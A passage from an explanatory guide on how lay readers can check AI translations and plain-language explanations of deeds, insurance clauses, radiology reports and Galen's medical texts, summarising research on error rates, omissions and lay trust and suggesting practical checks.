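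The highlights produced the most right answers but the lowest total score. People tended to replace every highlighted sentence, including many that were good enough. That would be sensible for a medicine label, where missing an error does much more harm than an unnecessary translation, but it could become expensive for a long family letter.

These highlights were also better than those a real reader would get, because the software that made them had a correct English version of the recording. At a 2023 competition that Martindale and Carpuat cite, the best systems for marking translation errors without a correct version to compare against scored below 0.3 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. Newer systems may do better, but words they leave unmarked may still be wrong.

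Practice made people with intermediate or fluent French better at choosing which sentences to replace. It did not help those with basic French, who tended to replace more sentences to be safe. Participants had most trouble learning that the system made more mistakes about sport than about science, and learned most easily from translations that were incomplete or unnatural. This fits the museum study, where visitors who knew some Spanish noticed broken English but not changed meanings.

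The sender experiments give only partial guidance about highlights. Highlighting Spanish words did little for people who couldn't read Spanish. English readers avoided some wrong answers when English words were highlighted, but they still couldn't tell which highlights to ignore. *Ouvia* (2026) found that lay users of speech translation changed their ratings of its usefulness after seeing signals about its quality. Ratings fell more among Hindi speakers, who had received poorer translations, than in a US group. The signals seem to have moved opinions in the right direction, but a rating doesn't show whether a user would catch a particular mistake.

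Marking the original as well might be more useful. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) tested highlights on phrases whose meaning differs between a Portuguese text and its English translation. Bilingual speakers found more negation errors, such as a missing "not", with these highlights. Martindale and Carpuat suggest that someone who knows only English could look up the marked foreign words in a dictionary, but the 2023 study did not test such users.

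### Questions for a reader

A reader can adapt the question method by having a model answer from the original. Suppose the man with the Ottoman deed has a transcription and an English translation. He writes questions about what matters to him and answers them from the English. He then gives a different chatbot only the transcription and asks the same questions in a new chat. The results might look like this:

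| Question | His answer from the translation | Chatbot's answer from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Who sold the property? | Mehmed, son of Ali | Mehmed, son of Ali |
| What was the price? | 1,500 kuruş | 1,500 kuruş |
| What did the buyer receive? | The orchard | A half share in the orchard |

He can't tell which answer to the third question is right, but he knows which phrase to show to someone who reads Ottoman Turkish. This is easier than comparing two full translations, where he could overlook a missing "half" among dozens of harmless differences.

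He should not write all the questions from the translation. If the translation leaves out a clause that lets the seller buy the orchard back, nothing in the English will prompt him to ask about it. He can have the second chatbot list the main facts in the original and turn them into questions before he gives it the translation. He should also avoid leading questions. "What did the buyer receive?" is better than "Did the buyer receive the whole orchard?", which invites the chatbot to agree.

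None of these experiments tested this version with readers. When Ki and colleagues developed AskQE, they found that answering questions from the foreign text worked less well than answering them from a back-translation into English. Their models were older and strongest in English, so today's chatbots may do better, especially in widely used languages. The man could first try the method on a published Ottoman Turkish deed that has a reliable English translation and see whether the chatbot's answers match the translation.

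## Technical language that the user can read but not judge

A patient with a pathology report can read every word but can't judge whether a chatbot's explanation of it is right. Readers of contracts and old medical books have the same difficulty.

Suppose a home insurance policy has this clause: "We will pay up to $5,000 for damage from a burst pipe, unless the home has been unoccupied for more than 30 consecutive days." The owner asks a chatbot to restate it in plain language. The table shows five ways the answer could go wrong.

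| Error | Plain version | What she might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | You get up to $5,000 if a pipe bursts. | She is covered during a six-week trip |
| Negation | You get up to $5,000 for a burst pipe only if the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row. | She is not covered while she lives there |
| Quantity | You get up to $5,000 for a burst pipe, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a year. | Several short trips would end her cover |
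| Scope | You get up to $5,000 for water damage, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days in a row. | A flood is covered |
| Term | You get up to $5,000 for a burst pipe, unless the home has been unfurnished for more than 30 days in a row. | She is covered during a six-week trip |

The last error is easy to make because insurers often distinguish an "unoccupied" home, where nobody is living, from a "vacant" one, which has neither residents nor furniture.

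The omitted condition is the hardest to notice. The policy pays when

burst pipe AND NOT (unoccupied for more than 30 consecutive days)

and the plain version reduces this to

burst pipe

The two rules give different answers only when a pipe bursts during a long absence. The policy supports every statement in the plain version, so the owner would find nothing wrong if she checked them one by one. She has to start from the clause in the policy and look for each part of it in the plain version.

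### Errors in explanations of medical scans

Researchers have studied AI explanations of radiology reports, in which doctors describe scans, more closely than AI explanations of contracts. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) changed terms in reports and checked whether AI summaries for patients reflected the changes. The table gives the share of changes each model missed.

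| Changed term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Description of a finding | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| How certain the radiologist was | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Disease or abnormality | 8.1% | 11.7% |

A summary was therefore more likely to name the right disease than to give the right location or degree of certainty. The difference between a possible tumour and a probable one can matter a great deal to a patient.

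The models also added invented content. Two radiologists and GPT-5 examined summaries of 105 reports, and at least two of the three found invented content in 66 of them. Of the 100 invented items, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't support, 15 were added reasoning, 12 were added expressions of certainty or doubt, and only two were diseases.

A wrong term for a disease can do serious harm. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* gives the example of a model that names hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, when the report describes metastases, tumors that have spread there from elsewhere. A patient might read both as "liver cancer", although their treatments may be quite different.

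Other studies found far fewer errors. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) combined 38 studies in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*. They estimate that 7.2 percent of AI-simplified reports had an error and 0.9 percent had a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Most of the 38 studies used older models, so the higher figure of 66 in 105 probably reflects stricter counting more than worse summaries.

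### Galen's theories and Galen's recipes

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, from February 2026, used two books by the second-century Greek physician Galen to find out where AI translations of technical writing fail. *On Mixtures*, which explains how the qualities of hot, cold, wet and dry combine in the body, has two recent English translations. The other, a long book of drug recipes, mostly for plasters to treat wounds, had no English translation.

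The researchers took ten passages of about 215 words from each book and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 translate them. At least two specialists then marked the errors in each of the 60 translations, without knowing which model had produced it, and settled their disagreements. They rated each error as neutral, minor, major or critical and calculated a score:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words

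In a 300-word translation, one critical error lowers the score by about 8 points, to 92. The pass mark was 87, so a translation could pass with an error that made it unsafe to use. The researchers therefore added a stricter standard for readers who can't check the Greek, under which any translation with a critical error failed.

| | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
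| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |
| Passed on score alone | 97% | 63% |
| Passed the stricter standard | 87% | 43% |

Gemini had the highest average on both books and GPT-5 the lowest, but all three models failed on the same two recipe passages. Those passages were crowded with ingredients and had 40 of the 57 critical errors. The models scored between 0 and 66 on them, but averaged 91.4 on the other eight recipe passages.

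Of the 57 critical errors, 20 involved minerals, 15 involved plants and 7 involved the properties of drugs. Even scholars are unsure what some of these terms mean, but specialists have no trouble with others, such as *elelisphakos*, a name for sage.

The researchers then tested whether rare words could predict the failures. They looked up each passage's vocabulary in a collection of 10 million words of ancient Greek, most of it literary, and counted a word as rare if it appeared fewer than 50 times. Rare words made up 41 and 43 percent of the vocabulary in the two failed passages and no more than 24 percent in any other. Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and the score was −0.97. Without the two failed passages it was −0.71, which could just about be chance with only eight passages. A very high share of rare words is therefore a strong warning,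 but a slightly higher share means little.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the specialists' scores. The study tested seven automatic scores, all of which compare a translation with one made by a person. For one of the failed passages, the specialists gave GPT-5's translation 0, while COMET, a program trained on human ratings, gave it 73 out of 100. BLEU, which counts matching phrases, gave 14 out of 100 to a translation that the specialists scored at 98. For *On Mixtures*, where most translations were good, none of the seven scores tracked the specialists' judgements at all.

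The models' success with *On Mixtures* may have come partly from memory, since their wording was closer to the published translations than to the specialists' new translation of the recipes. But memory alone wouldn't explain why the failures clustered around ingredients.

The researchers consider AI translations of Galen's explanatory prose broadly reliable for a non-expert who wants the main ideas. They advise such readers to check anything about substances, parts of the body or diseases against scholarly work. They also suggest telling the model to leave an uncertain term in Greek, with its best guess in brackets, as human translators do, though they didn't test this. All three models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may translate more of the terms correctly.

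### Looking for rare words

A lay user can base a rough check on this finding. She should apply the check to the original text, because the explanation may have replaced difficult terms with easy ones.

1. Mark every word in the original that you would not expect to see in a newspaper.
2. Find the sentences where the marks are closest together.
3. Treat the explanation of those sentences as provisional, and look up each marked word yourself.

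A pathology report might include the sentence "The polyp is a tubular adenoma with low-grade dysplasia." The patient would probably mark "tubular", "adenoma" and "dysplasia", a third of the words, so she should check the explanation of this sentence first.

The next sentence might be "The margin is positive." The words are all common, but a patient could easily take "positive" for good news. It means that abnormal cells reach the edge of the tissue the surgeon removed, so some may remain in her body. Similarly, "consideration" in a contract is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. She should therefore also mark ordinary words that seem out of place or oddly important.

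The 40 percent figure depends on the Greek collection and on how the researchers counted, so she can't rely on it as a threshold for danger. They expect rare terms to cause trouble in any specialised field, but they tested only Galen. The check also works less well for a contract, where the most serious mistakes are often in common words such as "unless".

For a text in a foreign language, the user can ask for a word-for-word gloss with the dictionary form of each word, then search for those forms online. If a word appears only in specialist works, the model probably saw few examples of it in training.

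### How well lay people judge AI explanations

People usually feel that they understand an AI explanation. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients were confident that they understood the AI summary in 116 of 118 responses, compared with 31 of 118 for the original report. Radiologists thought 83 percent of the summaries represented the findings very well or extremely well, so patients were confident that they understood some summaries that the radiologists rated lower.

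Across the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, lay people rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. Alabed and colleagues point out that people can misjudge how well they understand a report, and they call for tests with questions about its content.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, measured more directly whether people notice errors. They showed 15 short chatbot conversations about common health problems to 115 people. The chatbot gave inaccurate advice in five of the conversations.

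| Subject of the inaccurate advice | Judged it inaccurate | Neutral | Judged it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

On average, people recognised the inaccurate advice 58 percent of the time and judged it accurate 23 percent of the time. They judged 14 percent of the accurate advice to be inaccurate. Age, experience with chatbots and confidence in understanding health information had no clear effect on trust. A confident tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion.

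Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician review it, and all participants saw the conversations in the same order. The topics were also familiar. Most adults know enough about heartburn and fever to have a chance of noticing bad advice, but few know anything about dysplasia, so people would probably notice fewer errors in an explanation of a pathology report.

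Patients seem to trust AI text about as much as professional text, although the results vary. In one small study that Alabed and colleagues cite, 32 patients rated their trust in the radiologist's report at 4.48 out of 5 and in the AI version at 4.09. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, a randomised study of 61 patients, found equal trust in the two. An earlier experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), included AI answers of low accuracy. These averaged 4.06 for trust, compared with 4.26 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers. People therefore trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, as the difference was not statistically significant.

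In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated several models' medical answers favourably and saw little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when five doctors rated those answers as more accurate and complete. With so few participants this is only a hint, but it fits the insurance example, where the version without the exception is the easiest to read.

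The evidence on legal text is thinner. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from lawyers. The AI's advice was also more complex, scoring 72 on a readability scale to the lawyers' 57. The lawyers had to answer in a short summary, which they rarely do at work, so the comparison may have been unfair to them.

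None of these experiments measured how many readers notice a mistake planted in an explanation of a document. The nearest figure is the 58 percent from the chatbot conversations, which is only a rough guide.

### Asking for the source passage

The user can ask the chatbot to quote the passage that supports each statement in its explanation. She should then search the document for each quote, because the chatbot can misquote. If no passage supports a statement, the chatbot may have added it. This check should work well for catching unsupported follow-up advice, the most common invention in the radiology summaries. If the chatbot tells a patient to have another scan in six months, she can check whether the report mentions one.

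The chatbot can quote the text accurately and still explain it wrongly, for example by calling "The margin is positive" good news. Checking the quotations also can't reveal omissions, because the user checks only what the explanation includes.

In a contract, the words that limit a statement may be several pages away from it. The policyholder should ask the AI for every passage that affects its answer, including definitions and exclusions, and search the policy herself for "burst pipe" and "unoccupied".

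### Looking up terms

An independent glossary can show that an explanation misdefines a term, such as "metastases" or "positive margin". The patient could use one from a hospital or medical library. The policyholder should look first at the policy's own definitions, because a contract can define a word differently from a dictionary.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check because models can make the same mistakes, as they did when they chose the same wrong answers about Colombian law. A glossary also explains terms only one at a time, so the patient could learn what "dysplasia" means and still overlook the "no" in front of it.

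Alabed and colleagues cite research in which patients asked for glossaries and wanted to see the original report beside the simplified one. That doesn't show whether either aid helps patients find errors.

### Asking what is missing

The user can give a second chatbot both the original and the explanation and ask what the explanation leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well AI models find omissions in AI-written clinical notes, a similar task. The best set-ups caught only 25 to 37 percent.

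Professionals miss many omissions too. The same paper cites one study in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third, and another in which clinicians with the source document beside them caught about half. The tasks differed, so these figures don't show whether people or models are better at catching omissions.

Suppose that one explanation in five leaves out something important, and that the second chatbot catches 30 percent of these omissions and raises no false alarms. (These figures are invented.) If it replies that nothing is missing, the chance of an important omission falls only from 20 to about 15 percent. That reply is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is complete, though a list of missing points is useful.

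The user can do better by marking the small words that limit a statement, which she can recognise without being an expert, and then looking for each one in the explanation. In a contract these include "unless", "except", "only", "if", "subject to", "up to" and "at least", along with every number. In a medical report she should also mark "no", "possible", "probable" and "cannot exclude". In the insurance clause she would mark "up to", "$5,000", "unless", "more than", "30" and "consecutive". The shortest plain version has only the first two, so she would see that the other four are missing.

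This takes a few minutes per clause, which is too long for a whole policy, so she should use it on the parts she plans to rely on. None of these studies tested this method, or whether lay readers find more errors when given source passages or glossaries.

### Taking one question to a professional

A professional can judge what the words mean, but may not have time to go through a whole document. Alabed and colleagues cite a warning from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists that radiology departments can't handle large numbers of questions from patients. A short question that quotes the exact passage is easier to answer.

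| Too broad | Better |
|---|---|
| Is this explanation of my report right? | The report has "The margin is positive". Does that mean I need more surgery? |
| Can you check my policy? | I will be away for six weeks, and a neighbour will visit every day. Is the home "unoccupied" under this clause? |

A user may need a professional even when the explanation is accurate. The plain version could restate the clause perfectly and still leave it unclear whether the neighbour's daily visits count as occupation.

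A narrow question can also miss the problem, because the user may not know which passage matters. She could also ask, "Does anything else in the document change the answer?" None of the studies above measured how many errors such questions catch.

In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 survey, 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated health information with a health professional. 71 respondents were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of such information.

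### When US law requires a human translator

US law requires a professional check in one situation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation under it, which took effect in July 2024, includes a rule on machine translation. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the wording. If a hospital or other covered provider uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

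- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Instructions for taking medicine at home would normally qualify. A doctor's approval would not be enough unless the doctor was also a qualified translator. The experiment in which doctors judged Chinese translations they couldn't read shows why.

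The requirement remained in force in 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. The section on translation is not among the parts listed in the Federal Register notice (2026). In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which are the legal basis for language assistance. On 20 July, the translation rule was still in the government's online edition of the regulations, which is kept up to date but is not the official legal text.

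Three days later, HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law. Such liability applies when a policy harms one group more than others, even without intent to discriminate. The announcement concerned the Title VI regulations, which are separate from the rule on machine translation.

The rule applies to the provider, not to a patient who uses a chatbot at home. A patient who receives a translated document from a hospital can ask whether a qualified translator reviewed it. The rule doesn't cover plain-language explanations in English, so the patient with the pathology report has to arrange her own check.
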